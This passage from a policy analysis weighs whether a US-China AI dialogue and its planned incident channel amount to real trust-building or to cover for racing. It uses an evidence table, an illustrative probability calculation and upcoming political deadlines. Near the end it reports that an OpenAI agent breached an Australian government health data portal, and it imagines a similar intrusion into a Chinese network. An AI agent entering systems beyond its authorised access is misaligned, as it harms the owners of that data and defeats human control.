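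| New building programmes | Present | Data centres promoted alongside the guardrails; link to the talks weak | KJZZ |
| Talks cited against limits | Absent | Trump cited China's position, not the talks | Roytburg |

This record does not clearly favour either claim. The agenda has grown, as the stepping-stone claim predicts, but a government seeking cover could also add topics when nothing is in writing. The building has continued, which both claims predict at this stage.

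It is also too early to conclude much from the absence of concrete measures. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for November was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, so there was no reason to expect inspections by December. Suppose, for illustration, that the two governments have a 40 per cent chance of publishing a definition of "incident" in any half-year if they are building trust, and a 10 per cent chance if they want cover. Six months without a definition would cut the odds in favour of trust-building by a third, since 0.6/0.9 is about 0.67. Two years without one would cut them by four-fifths, since (0.6/0.9)⁴ is about 0.20. Publishing the definition would multiply the odds by four. A missing definition should therefore worry an observer much more in 2028 than in 2026.

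### What outsiders may misread

Secrecy can hide the most valuable evidence. A government will report an accident more readily if the report stays private, so an incident channel that works well can look to outsiders like one that nobody uses. The two governments could make the difference easier to see by publishing how many messages they exchanged each year and how quickly they replied, without describing the incidents.

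A government may also contain both people who want restraint and people who want cover for racing, and an average score would describe neither group. Views on chips are a poor way to tell them apart. KJZZ reports that Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, is more hawkish towards China than Lutnick, who favours selling it chips. Scoring each institution separately would be more useful, because the Treasury might hold regular sessions with Beijing while the Pentagon changed nothing, and a treaty would need both departments.

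Officials can also learn to stage any sign they know observers watch for. As the Soviet officials who presented the tainted-meat story abroad showed, sending experts does not guarantee honesty. If journalists start counting engineers in delegations, governments will send more engineers. Observers can then check whether the same people came back and whether any laboratory changed its tests afterward. An outside check is harder to stage if the visitors choose the site and the time.

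### Events that would change the score

The G20 leaders meet in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding that specified which military actions count as "major" would supply the narrower terms that are now absent. An announcement that the AI teams had met in November, with the names of those who attended, would settle two of the unknowns, but another warm statement about human control would not settle any.

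The two American bills on military AI, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they pass, or the Pentagon adopts similar rules, the United States will have a domestic rule that matches what it told China. Beijing could do the same by publishing an order to its own armed forces.

The trade truce expires on 10 January. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a collapse of the truce would be the best test so far of whether the dialogue can survive a crisis. A working session held on schedule in the following weeks would be strong evidence that both governments value the dialogue, while suspending it along with the tariff talks would show that it was easy to give up.

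Nobody can choose when an incident will test the incident channel. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese network in the same way, investigators could compare when the company told Washington with when Washington told Beijing. By 25 September 2027, a year after the presidents agreed to set up the channel, both governments should be able to say who answers it and what they have agreed to report.
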